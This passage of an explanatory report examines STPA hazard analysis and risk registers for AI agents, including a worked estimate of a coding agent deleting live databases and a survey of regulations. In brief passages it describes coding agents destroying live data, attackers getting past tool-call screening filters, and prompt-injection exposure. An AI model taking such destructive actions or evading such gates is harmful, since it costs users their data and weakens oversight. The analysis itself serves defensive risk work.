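Thomas and Young both helped develop versions of STPA, so they benefit if failed projects turn out not to have used it properly. Their explanation seems fair given 57 zeros out of 70, although the standard only came out in March 2025, so the team could not have followed it from the start. But a company has to budget for STPA as its own staff would carry it out, and in this case a capable team worked for years and achieved little.

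According to Thomas and Van Houdt, a facilitator typically needs years of experience leading large STPA projects. The Stuttgart students managed after two hours of training, but they had small systems, full documentation and a worked example to follow. An agent with a dozen tools and incomplete documentation is probably closer to the government project than to the students' systems.

STPA is also difficult for software companies to use. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) cites earlier research in which STPA looked useful for machine-learning products, but it took too long for rapid development and developers often lacked the safety expertise to do it well. A shared risk register avoids much of this difficulty.

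### Language models as analysts

Hong and colleagues propose having a language model do much of the analysis. They tried OpenAI's GPT-4o on a hiking-trail chatbot based on an existing AllTrails assistant. With the model's help, they listed 20 stakeholder groups, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2. The model then helped merge the hazards into 50, while a person decided how fine the distinctions should be.

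Some of the results are useful. Hong and colleagues say they would not have thought of the chatbot recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in hazardous conditions. Other entries are barely hazards, such as the lack of a central dashboard, which is a missing feature. One loss, "lack of personalization", almost repeats the hazard it comes from, that users cannot customise the system. Even the merged list is about five times as long as Leveson and Thomas recommend.

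Software can prevent some omissions. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action. The model has to fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't skip cases such as a command that comes too late. But the model still chooses the losses, hazards and controllers. If it leaves out the engineer who can restore a backup, the tool will create no slots for that engineer's commands.

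One experiment in the paper partly measures what models miss. The models analysed the tool's own design, and the researchers checked how many of the paper's 29 safety principles appeared in the results. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together recovered 26, while a weaker pair recovered 15, which suggests that the choice of model matters a lot. The check looks for particular wording, so a match shows that the analysis mentions a principle but not that it applies the principle correctly. The 29 principles also came from the researchers' own STPA of such tools, so the experiment does not show what an independent safety engineer would have added.

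The same paper shows that agreement between analyses is hard to measure. At first the tool compared entries by their identifiers and reported total disagreement, because different models had given the same controllers different names. The tool was then changed to count shared words. Comparing entries by meaning instead raised the measured agreement by 43 to 61 percentage points for most kinds of entry. Anyone comparing human teams would have the same problem, since two people can describe one hazard in different words.

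### The cost of checking the results

When hazards take little effort to generate, much of the work shifts to reviewing them. At two minutes per hazard, reading all 1,159 hazards for the hiking chatbot would take about 39 hours. The merged list of 50 is much faster to read, but the reviewer has to trust that merging didn't remove anything important. Hong and colleagues also got 10 to 15 possible safeguards for each hazard, or 500 to 750 if they did this for all 50.

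Long lists are also hard to review well. Someone who has accepted 300 plausible hazards may stop reading carefully, as people do when an agent keeps asking them to approve harmless commands. A reviewer who only reads what the model wrote is also unlikely to notice what it left out.

It may therefore work better for people who know the system to write the losses and draw the control diagram themselves, because an omission there affects everything that follows. The model can then fill in the table of unsafe control actions, which is repetitive work, and a reviewer can check each entry against the diagram. This would save less time than automating everything, but the company would at least have thought about who controls the agent.

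Someone still has to decide which hazards to work on. Hong and colleagues chose three from their list of 50: poor personalisation, the missing dashboard, and the lack of a way for users to withdraw consent. They did not develop safeguards for trail recommendations in hazardous conditions, although that hazard seems the most likely to kill a hiker. They only meant to illustrate the method, and a real company would probably choose differently, but the list gave them no basis for deciding where to start.

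## Ranking and accepting risks without a likelihood score

Hong and colleagues could pick three hazards from their list of 50 fairly freely because nobody was about to release their chatbot. A company that deploys an agent has to decide what to fix first, when to stop analysing, and how much risk to accept. The list may be long. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a joint project with the UK's aviation regulator that identified 318 unsafe control actions for electric aircraft that take off vertically. With Thomas's four broad scenarios for each action, that makes 1,272 scenarios.

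Older methods produce long lists too. Leveson reports that a team at a fertilizer plant produced 436 actions using HAZOP (hazard and operability study), which looks for deviations from normal operation. The owner of a risk register would sort such a list by likelihood times impact, but an STPA analyst has to rank it another way or reintroduce likelihood.

### Leveson's case against probabilities

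In *Discussion of Some FAQ Submitted by Workshop Attendees*, Leveson (2024) answers people who need a risk number by asking whether a bad number is worse than none. She argues that analysts can't simply attach probabilities to STPA scenarios because design errors and software have none. One of her examples is a system with two pressure relief valves, the second a backup for the first. Suppose each valve sticks once in 1,000 uses (an invented figure). Multiplying gives a one-in-a-million chance that both stick. But in one of Leveson's scenarios, the first valve sticks, and the software still tells the operator it is open because it reports the valve as open as soon as it sends the command. The operator sees no reason to open the second valve, and the system explodes. The risk is then about one in 1,000, because the backup stays closed when the first valve sticks.

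Software also has no wear rate from which to estimate a probability of failure. Leveson points out that it usually causes losses by doing exactly what its developers intended, in circumstances where that is unsafe. She objects to assigning probabilities to human error for a similar reason. Engineers tend to treat a departure from the prescribed procedure as an error, comparable to a broken part. According to her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), operators depart from procedures all the time, even in nuclear power plants, and usually for sensible reasons such as time pressure. Almost none of these departures cause trouble, so counting them does little to predict accidents.

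Leveson's evidence from practice is mostly military. *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (Leveson, 2019) compares an STPA of the Black Hawk helicopter with its official risk assessment, which rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable. The assessors relied on redundant hardware and rigorous software development. Redundancy protects against worn-out parts, but two identical units share any design error. The STPA found realistic ways that every failure the assessors had called improbable could happen. In another case, a navy relied on the official assessment of a ship, ignored the STPA, and put the ship into service. Within two months it hit a nuclear submarine, in a way that Leveson says resembled one of the STPA's scenarios.

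These cases, which come from an advocate of STPA, show that official likelihood ratings can be badly wrong, but not how often they are right. Leveson also describes some of the Black Hawk scenarios as "relatively likely", so she still judges likelihood, but without putting figures on it.

The argument about software applies less well to language models. An agent given the same task a hundred times may get it right 97 times, so its developers can measure an error rate. That rate changes with the tasks, the instructions and the model version, but a company whose agent runs thousands of commands a month has data that the designers of a new helicopter lack. Leveson's point about timing still holds, because developers can't measure an error rate before they have built the agent or chosen its tools.

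### Safeguards that need no probability

If a coding agent's login gives access only to the test databases, the agent can't use it to delete live tables, however often it tries, so the owner doesn't need to estimate how often that would be. The safeguard does depend on certain facts, such as the agent having no other key within reach, and at PocketOS it had one. But checking for stray keys is easier than estimating how often a model will misread its surroundings.

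For safeguards that work only some of the time, however, the company has to estimate how many attacks or bad commands to expect. Doshi and colleagues observe that a second model screening an agent's tool calls mostly raises the chance of catching an attack, while a persistent attacker may need to succeed only once. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through. Similarly, a tired reviewer might miss one bad command in ten, which could mean one accident a decade or one a week, depending on how many bad commands arrive.

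Blocking actions also makes the agent less useful. A company could forbid it to change tables at all, but then it would be nearly useless, and whether that trade is worthwhile depends partly on how often the agent would have done harm. Doshi and colleagues want guarantees instead of probabilistic safeguards, but they also expect developers to set rules based on the severity and likelihood of the risks those developers will accept.

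### The criticism from risk science

Bjerga, Aven and Zio (2016), in *Uncertainty treatment in risk analysis of complex systems*, examined how STPA and another systems method deal with uncertainty. They found that such methods may reduce surprises by helping analysts understand the system and its risks better, but concluded that decisions about risk also need support from other approaches. The coding agent's owner needs that support because a scenario in which the agent mistakes the live database for a test one doesn't show whether the mistake has turned up in a hundred test runs or the analyst has only imagined it.

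Leveson would reply that using an expert's guess in place of missing data is worse than giving no number. She complains that assessors either leave out software and people or make up probabilities for them "out of thin air". If an expert has no data on how often agents confuse databases, writing down 4% adds no information, and the next reader may mistake the figure for a measurement.

That is a good objection to numbers without evidence, but ranking risks without a number still takes judgement. Suppose the owner fixes the shared login before the half-finished migrations, although either could cause customers to lose their records. The owner must think the login is more likely to cause trouble, would do more damage, or is easier to fix. If the owner writes down the reason, a colleague can challenge it.

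### Ranking by the linked loss

An analyst can rank STPA results by the worst loss each one can lead to. This needs no arithmetic, so it can't produce the rank reversals that come from multiplying ratings, but it can produce many ties. In the Vibe Coder analysis, losing customers' records ranks above losing employees' work. All three hazards can lead to the loss of customers' records, so all eight unsafe control actions tie for first place.

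According to Leveson, one fault of risk matrices is that a worst-case analysis gives every event a high severity. STPA is a worst-case method, so ties in severity are hard to avoid. The owner could break some of them by dividing the loss into levels, for instance by separating records that someone can restore within an hour from records that are permanently lost.

### The electric aircraft framework

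El Badaoui and colleagues split each of their five losses, which included deaths and injuries, damage to the aircraft and lost customers, into four levels. The regulator, an air traffic service, an aircraft operator and a company that runs landing sites each proposed a ranking of the 20 results, then agreed on a joint one. Total fatalities got 20 points and a minor disruption of a flight's mission got 1. An unsafe control action gets the points of the worst loss it can lead to.

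If they had stopped there, they would have had a defensible ranking with fewer ties. Instead they multiply the points by a second rank, for the controller's place in the control diagram. The regulator is at the top with 6 and the aircraft's commander is at the bottom with 1, because a bad decision by the regulator can affect many operators at once. These are some of the results:

| Unsafe control action | Worst loss | Loss points | Controller rank | Product |
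|---|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator certifies an aircraft too late for its planned flight | Serious loss of customer satisfaction | 12 | 6 | 72 |
| An aerodrome with a full holding area does not tell aircraft to wait outside it | Total fatalities | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| The operator miscalculates weight and balance, and the flight takes off | Total fatalities | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| The regulator approves a scheduled flight some weeks late | Partial loss of the mission | 4 | 6 | 24 |
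| The commander asks to land too late, in poor visibility at a busy aerodrome | Total fatalities | 20 | 1 | 20 |

Paperwork that delays a flight scores higher than a mistake that could kill everyone on board. The loss points are only ranks, so multiplying them causes the same problem as in a risk register. Minor injuries have 10 points, so an unsafe command from the regulator that caused them would score 60, three times as much as the commander's late request to land.

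The product is only one axis of a five-by-five matrix. For the other, experts score each unsafe control action on how much it would disrupt operations, how critical it is, how hard it is to detect, and how many other organisations it affects. They also score likelihood, giving 1 if existing regulations don't deal with the problem and it is likely to happen, and 0 if they do and it isn't. The experts consider the late landing request much more urgent than either of the regulator's delays, so their axis partly corrects the error.

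El Badaoui and colleagues rescale these scores and add them up. They then vary each score at random by up to 10%, repeat this a thousand times, and use the average and spread of the resulting ranks. They say that this makes the ranking less subjective. The method shows which ranks change when the scores vary slightly, but not whether the experts were right. The variation is also too small to represent real disagreement, because most scores run from 1 to 3, and changing a 2 to a 3 raises it by 50%. A likelihood of 0 stays at 0 whatever the random factor. Two of the experts ranked the full holding area and the weight miscalculation in opposite orders, and varying their scores at random doesn't show which expert had the better reasons.

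Each band of the matrix spans a fifth of the highest score in the set. If engineers fix the worst problem and remove it from the list, other entries can move up a band although nothing about them has changed. Relative bands may suit a team deciding what to do next, but not a manager who wants to know whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Project participants found the framework useful for communication and early decisions, which is plausible given how many organisations had to agree. But it classed 110 of the 318 entries as high priority, so someone still had to decide which of those to address first. The controller rank would be a poor guide for a coding agent. The deploying team, at the top of the diagram, would get 4 and the agent, just above the database, would get 1, so a late decision by the team could easily outrank the agent's deletion of a live database.

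### Strength of controls in place of likelihood

Leveson's proposal keeps the risk matrix but changes both axes. Analysts assign severity to hazards, which they can trace to losses, instead of to the failures of single components. They replace likelihood with the strength of the potential controls. In a simple version, a cause that designers can eliminate ranks best, followed by one that they can make rarer or control through design, then one that people or systems can detect and deal with after it occurs. A cause that only training and procedures can address ranks worst.

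For the coding agent, the shared login gets the best rank because the company can replace it with one that can access only the test databases. An approver who stops reading requests gets a poor rank if the only remedy is to tell people to pay attention. Assessors can base these ranks on the design, but an estimate of how often an approver stops reading would be little more than a guess.

But Leveson ranks potential controls, so a problem with an excellent solution ranks low even if nobody has implemented the solution. A team working down the matrix would leave the shared login until last, although it is dangerous today and easy to fix. Leveson's matrix is mainly for deciding where to focus effort early in a project, before engineers have built the controls. An owner with a running agent should rank each cause twice, once for the controls already in place and once for the controls available.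 A large gap between the two ranks shows where a fix would help most.

The ranks also have the faults of ordinal scores. They compress ranges, since "controlled through design" covers both a filter that stops half of all bad commands and one that stops 99.9%. They can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose one cause occurs daily and a design feature catches it 99% of the time, while another occurs once in ten years and the company relies on training. The daily cause gets through nearly four times a year and the rare one at most once a decade, yet the rare one has the worse rank. Leveson admits that the ranking may be too simple and that the revised matrix doesn't avoid all the old problems. In an earlier project for NASA, experts rated the cost, difficulty and effectiveness of possible safeguards for hundreds of designs for crewed space missions, and software combined the ratings as weighted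 averages. These averages allow finer distinctions, but averaging ranks assumes that the steps between them are equal.

McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea numerically in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, which assesses how benchmarks, the standard tests for language models, can mislead people who rely on them. Every problem starts with a likelihood of 1, and only a documented safeguard can lower it. Two safeguards that each halve the likelihood reduce it to 0.25. Starting from the worst case is a good habit because optimistic guesses can't lower the likelihood. But the multiplication assumes that the safeguards fail independently, as in the calculation for the two relief valves.

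In their study, five reviewers checked one benchmark against 196 possible safeguards and agreed unanimously on 117. Overall agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The disagreements came mostly from reviewers' mistakes and subjective assessments. The reviewers had only public documents, so a company examining its own agent should do better, but judging controls instead of likelihood doesn't end disputes between raters.

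### From loss scenarios to a causal model

A company can also keep likelihood and estimate it more carefully. The analyst turns a loss scenario into a chain or network of causes, gives each link a range of probabilities, and calculates a range for the probability of the loss. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for doing this for AI risks and reports on a workshop with 22 experts. It focuses on catastrophic misuse, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, and on some cases of loss of control, but many of the problems it describes also apply to a coding agent.

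A method published by Murray and colleagues in 2025 breaks a scenario into how often someone starts an attack, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much harm results. Past data provides a baseline. Experts then estimate how much an AI system would change each figure, given its scores on relevant tests. A computer draws thousands of random values from the estimated ranges to produce a range for yearly damage.

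Jackson and some colleagues had earlier proposed another method that uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. The network can show that a gate is less reliable when the agent's summary is wrong, which plain multiplication leaves out. But standard Bayesian networks can't contain loops, and an STPA control structure consists of loops. An analyst who converts a control structure into a Bayesian network has to extend the network or leave out some of the feedback. The number of probabilities to estimate can also grow exponentially as the network gets more complex.

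Better structure doesn't produce better data. Benchmarks mostly show whether a model can do something, not how often it will do it in use. McGregor and colleagues identified 57 ways benchmarks can mislead, and all 26 benchmarks they examined had significant weaknesses in at least one respect. Incident records often leave out which tools or capabilities were involved. Few experts understand both AI and the field in question, so some researchers ask language models to play the experts. The models' estimates sometimes agree closely with human ones, but Jackson and colleagues warn of circularity, since the models are of the same kind as the systems being assessed.

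Adding detail to a risk model can make it worse. Going from five uncertain quantities to ten raises the number of pairs that might be correlated from 10 to 45. Most current models treat the quantities as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. Workshop participants doubted that complex models were worth building on such sparse data, because the models can appear accurate while relying on poorly grounded assumptions.

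The biggest difficulty is checking the results, because the catastrophes haven't happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions. If the models disagree about the yearly damage but all rank safeguard A above B and B above C, the company still has a basis for choosing A. A coding agent's mistaken commands, however, are common enough to count, so its owner can compare last quarter's forecast with that quarter's log.

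### A range for one scenario

In this example, the coding agent mistakes the live database for a test one and sends it a deletion command, which the permission gate may or may not stop. All the numbers are invented.

| Quantity | Evidence | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands that change tables | Last year's log | 20,000 a year | Treated as known |
| Error rate: commands that would delete live data by mistake | 2 of 5,000 commands in a realistic trial | 0.04% | 0.005% to 0.14% |
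| Block rate: mistaken deletions that the gate stops | 45 of 50 planted by testers | 90% | 78% to 97% |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which are wide because the tests were small. The calculation is:

deletions per year = commands × error rate × (1 − block rate)

The best estimates give 20,000 × 0.0004 × 0.1, or 0.8 deletions a year. The favourable ends of both ranges give about 0.03 a year, or one deletion in 30 years, and the unfavourable ends give about 6 a year. The two rates are unlikely to be at their extremes together, so a simulation that draws them at random gives a narrower range, roughly 0.2 to 4 a year.

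The narrower range is still too wide for a precise ranking, but the company can use it to decide what to test next. The error rate is uncertain by a factor of about 30, and the share of mistakes that get past the gate by a factor of about 7, so the company would learn most from more trials of the agent. Even if the agent had made no mistakes in 5,000 commands, the true error rate could be as high as 0.06%, which would mean 12 mistakes a year for the gate to catch.

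The formula also assumes that the gate stops real mistakes as often as planted ones, which the STPA has already given reason to doubt. If the testers wrote accurate summaries for their planted commands, the approver had a fair chance of spotting them. But when the agent is confused about which database it is using, its summary will repeat the mistake. If the gate stops only 20% of those commands, the estimate rises from 0.8 deletions a year to 6.4. The loss scenario describes this problem directly, but an analyst with only the test results would have no reason to suspect it. The testers should therefore replay the agent's own mistakes, with the summaries it wrote at the time.

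The estimate also helps the company choose safeguards. An improved gate that misses half as many mistakes would halve the number of deletions. A login restricted to the test databases would eliminate the deletions from this scenario, however often the agent is confused, so the company could make that change before paying for further trials. It would need the better estimates mainly if some tasks required access to live data.

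### Deciding what to accept

Jackson and colleagues describe a proposal by Touzet and colleagues to combine the two approaches, using guarantees against events that are unacceptable in any circumstances and probabilities for everything else. The company might decide never to accept a permanent loss of live records caused by the coding agent. Engineers would then enforce that limit outside the agent, through restricted logins and through backups that the agent can't reach. The company might tolerate two deletions a year if someone can reverse each one within an hour.

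The best estimate of 0.8 is within the company's tolerance of two, but the upper end of the simulated range, 4, exceeds it. Jackson and colleagues suggest that decisions about risk thresholds may need conservative, upper-end estimates, while rougher figures may be enough for choosing between safeguards. By that standard, the company shouldn't yet accept the risk, but it knows enough to start fixing the login.

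The analysts can also use the tolerance to decide when to stop. They need detailed scenarios and estimates for a hazard only while the answer could change what the company does. If a restricted login and a tested backup already deal with every broad scenario for a deletion, another week studying why the agent might delete tables probably won't be worth it. The clean-up rule that erases old records would still need attention, because it works without the agent's login.

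The company accepts each risk based on assumptions that may stop being true. Leveson observes that most accidents follow a change in the assumptions behind a safe design, and suggests treating such changes as warning signs. For the coding agent, these assumptions would include what its login can access, the model version used in the trial, and the 20,000 commands it runs a year. If it starts running 60,000 a year, the expected number of deletions triples even if its error rate per command stays the same.

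## What laws, standards and company policies require

None of the main AI laws and standards requires a company to multiply likelihood and impact ratings or fill in a coloured matrix, though a company may keep scoring its agents this way because it assumes a regulator or auditor expects it to. Nearly all of these laws and standards do call for some estimate of likelihood, which basic STPA doesn't provide.

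### The EU AI Act

In the European Commission's online edition of the EU AI Act, *Article 3* defines risk as "the probability of an occurrence of harm" combined with the severity of that harm. *Article 9* requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, carry out an "estimation and evaluation" of risks, adopt safeguards, and repeat the process throughout the system's life. The provider must document all this, but Article 9 doesn't mention a register, a matrix or a score.

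Much of it suits STPA. A provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the risks that remain, and finally give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Leveson ranks potential controls in nearly the same order. The provider must also judge both the residual risk "associated with each hazard" and the overall residual risk to be acceptable. The Act's definitions don't include "hazard", so a provider could plausibly use STPA's meaning. An analysis like the Vibe Coder's would then need three hazard judgements instead of one for each of 32 scenarios.

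The risk estimate is harder to get from STPA, because the Act's definition of risk includes probability. If the agent's login can't open the live database, a provider could probably explain in a sentence why a deletion by that route is very unlikely. If a permission gate stops only some bad commands, the provider would need evidence of how many it stops. Article 9 also requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A threshold for the gate might be the minimum share of planted deletion commands it must stop.

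These duties cover only high-risk systems, such as AI for employment, education, credit assessment or law enforcement. A coding assistant would not normally be high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants probably would. A company that builds such an agent for its own use can also be a provider, because the definition includes anyone who develops a system and puts it into service under their own name.

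The duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery, toys and lifts.

### The EU Code of Practice

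Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have separate obligations under the Act. They can demonstrate compliance by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The chairs who drafted its safety chapter assumed it would concern only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A firm that rents a model for its coding assistant is not one of them, but the Code is still worth reading because it is unusually specific about what a risk estimate can look like.

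Signatories to the Code agree to "estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. They can present the estimate as a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or in another adequate format, and they can use words instead of numbers. One of the Code's examples is a matrix entry with "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". A risk register would therefore meet this requirement, but an STPA without likelihoods would need to add them, perhaps with just one rough word per risk.

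The Code also requires "a structured process" for identifying risks. This process starts from a list of risk types in an appendix, so it is more like looking up risks in a catalogue than doing STPA. STPA would be more useful in the next step, where the company develops scenarios for each risk and decides how many it needs and how detailed they should be.

When deciding whether to release a model, signatories compare it with measurable tiers that they have defined mainly by the model's capabilities. They must leave a safety margin, partly in case someone bypasses or disables a safeguard. They must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for going ahead would no longer hold. An STPA analyst who has recorded the assumptions behind each safeguard has already done much of this work, but a typical risk register has no column for those assumptions.

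### International standards and NIST

ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management, provides guidance, and organisations cannot be certified against it. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites it for the principle that organisations should identify, analyse and evaluate risks systematically. The 2018 edition lists likelihood as a factor to consider but lets organisations choose the technique.

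Its companion, IEC 31010, describes several dozen techniques, including FMEA, HAZOP, fault trees and Bayesian networks. It also covers risk registers and matrices, which it treats as ways of recording and reporting risks. The 2019 edition doesn't list STPA, which can make STPA harder to justify to a sceptical auditor. But the list isn't meant to be exhaustive, so an organisation can use STPA and still follow the guide.

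ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts the ISO 31000 process to AI, is also guidance. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, has more force because auditors can certify an organisation against it. The organisation must assess the consequences of each risk and, "where applicable", its realistic likelihood. It must then set priorities and get management to approve the residual risks. The஁words "where applicable" seem to leave some room for hazards whose likelihood nobody can sensibly estimate.

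ISO/IEC 42001 also calls for an assessment process that gives consistent and comparable results when repeated. Neither method guarantees this, because assessors who use risk matrices often disagree, and nobody has properly tested whether two STPA teams would agree.

In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, NIST asks organisations to document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact they identify, and to set priorities by impact, likelihood and available resources. An STPA without likelihoods fits this framework worse than it fits the ISO standards. But NIST doesn't prescribe a scale, a matrix or a level of tolerable risk, so an organisation could record likelihood as a range from a trial instead of a rating from 1 to 5.

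### Guidance written for agents

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes risk as "a function of likelihood and impact" and lists factors that affect each. Impact depends, for example, on whether the agent can change data and whether anyone can reverse the change. Likelihood depends on the agent's autonomy, the complexity of its task and its exposure to outside systems. The organisation then decides whether the residual risk is tolerable. IMDA doesn't prescribe a scale or a matrix.

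An assessor can judge all of IMDA's likelihood factors from an agent's design, without knowing how often agents fail. For example, an agent that reads the open web is more exposed to prompt injection than one that reads an internal knowledge base. But these factors only help to compare agents, and don't show how often any of them will fail.

IMDA recommends making the risk assessment more rigorous through threat modelling. Analysts work out the sequences of steps an attacker might take, then use them in the assessment. STPA could do the same for accidents by supplying loss scenarios for a risk register, which would be consistent with the framework's approach.

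IMDA revised the framework in May 2026. Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* reports that the revision draws on feedback from more than 60 organisations and adds a discussion of the risks of many agents interacting. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the revision also includes case studies of how organisations have dealt with third-party agents and with automation bias, people's tendency to trust an automated system too much. The discussion of interacting agents is useful given the message board incident at OpenAI, where the links between agents mattered more than any single agent's task.

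Inside Global Tech reports that CNIL, the French data protection authority, has published a note on agentic AI and data protection. European data protection law describes risks to people in terms of likelihood and severity. Singapore's guidelines on AI risk for financial institutions also cover agents, but they were still a proposal when Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* described them. The same article describes Singapore's existing AI frameworks and guidelines as non-binding.

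### Where STPA already has a formal place

In the car and aircraft industries, which already use STPA widely, it works alongside methods that rate or calculate how often something happens.

Carmakers follow ISO 26262 for hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics and software. They rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure and controllability, and the three ratings determine how strict the development process has to be. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a camera misreads an unusual scene. It includes an example of STPA in an informative annex, which carmakers can follow but don't have to. The engineering society SAE International also has a recommended practice for STPA, J3187.

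The exposure rating in ISO 26262 could be a good model for agents. It measures how often a car is in a situation where a fault would be dangerous, such as driving fast on a wet road, not how often the software fails. The owner of a coding assistant could count how often the assistant runs with access to live data. Controllability would be the chance that someone can still step in. That chance is close to zero for an agent that deletes a volume in nine seconds.

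US and European regulators require catastrophic failure conditions in large passenger aircraft to be extremely improbable, which their guidance puts at about one per billion flight hours. Manufacturers use fault trees and similar calculations to show that they meet this requirement. SAE's aircraft safety committee has worked on guidance for using STPA in civil aircraft development, and most of the aviation experts in Thomas and Van Houdt's evaluation wanted safety assessments to include STPA. Manufacturers would still have to meet the one-in-a-billion requirement if STPA were added.

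These precedents give a company a respectable reason to use STPA to look for hazards. They are weaker support for using it alone.

### What AI companies disclose

The leading AI developers publish safety frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Mylius reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI and found workshops with experts, internal discussions and forecasting, but no systematic method for identifying hazards. Mylius recommends using STPA to complement the companies' existing practices or to check what they have covered.

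In a December 2025 evaluation, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria and found little commitment to looking for unknown risks. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%. Its score for risk analysis and evaluation would be only 39%, the lowest of the four areas, so companies have few good examples to copy there.

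All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many of their thresholds use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. STPA wouldn't fix this, because it doesn't define an acceptable level of risk either. On responsibility for risk, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

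Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written down, which may differ from what the companies do, and checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. They also expect a company to state its tolerance as a probability and severity of harm, so one that relied on STPA alone would lose points however well it carried out the analysis. The scores apply to the frameworks as they stood in 2025, and companies revise these documents, sometimes weakening a commitment without explaining why.

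The wording of these frameworks now has legal consequences. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The fines could lead companies to keep their commitments more carefully or to commit to less.

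Cost is probably not the main obstacle to a more systematic search. Mylius describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects whose early discovery, by an estimate made afterwards, "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". The engineers' time was a small expense for a company of that size.

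### What a company would still have to produce

If the owner of a coding assistant switched from a register to STPA, someone would still have to be accountable for each risk. The control diagram shows who can give each command, but not who is accountable. In the Vibe Coder analysis, an engineer approves or refuses deletions but may have no authority to redesign the approval gate or pay for better backups. The risk owner should have that authority. IMDA suggests that senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and which data they can access, product teams build, test and monitor them, and security teams define protections and run simulated attacks.

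The board also needs to see all the company's agents together, which is impractical with forty separate analyses that each have their own losses and diagram. If the company wrote one list of losses for every analyst to use, the board could see which agents could cause customers to lose records, and which of the requirements meant to prevent that are still unmet. But it still couldn't tell whether to spend more on the agents' risks than on, say, the risk that a major supplier goes bankrupt, since that comparison needs some idea of likelihood.

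Someone has to accept and sign for the residual risk. STPA gives that person a list of unmet requirements and the loss each could lead to, which is easier to understand than a risk register score of 12.

Finally, the assessment needs a date for its next review. Under the Code of Practice, signatories must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner after a serious incident or if safeguards become less effective. The company can use the assumptions recorded in the STPA as triggers for these earlier reviews.

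### One finding as a register entry

A company can meet most of these needs by keeping its register and filling it in with results from the STPA. The table shows how to do this for one unsafe control action from the Vibe Coder analysis. The owner and the dates are invented.

| Register column | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The gate approves a deletion that will reach live data | Unsafe control action |
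| Consequence | The records of a live app are missing, and customers lose records that they need | Hazard H1 and loss L1 |
| Causes | The approver sees only the agent's mistaken summary, or has stopped reading requests | Loss scenarios |
| Impact | Highest level | The stakeholders' ranking of losses |
| Likelihood | | Nothing in the STPA |
| Safeguards | The login opens only test databases; the gate shows the real command and its target; engineers can reverse deletions | Requirements |
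| Owner | Head of engineering | Management |
| Residual risk | Not accepted until the new login is in place | Management, using the list of unmet requirements |
| Next review | 1 June 2027, or on any change to the login, the gate or the model | Management, using the recorded assumptions |

The likelihood column is still empty because management can't fill it by making decisions, as it can with the last three columns. Typing in a 3 just so the spreadsheet can calculate a score would be the worst way to fill it. If the company has run a trial of the agent and the gate, it can enter the resulting range of deletions per year and note how the range was derived. Otherwise it can write "unknown" and name a test that would provide an estimate. After the company restricts the login, it can enter "very unlikely by this route" and give the restriction as the reason.

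The company also has to choose how much of the analysis each row covers. A register with a row for each of the 32 scenarios would repeat the same few safeguards, and a threshold might remove scenarios one at a time even though together they make the hazard fairly likely. A register with one row per hazard is short enough for a board to read and matches the judgement that Article 9 requires. Engineers could keep the longer table of unsafe control actions separately and put each action's number in the matching row of the register.
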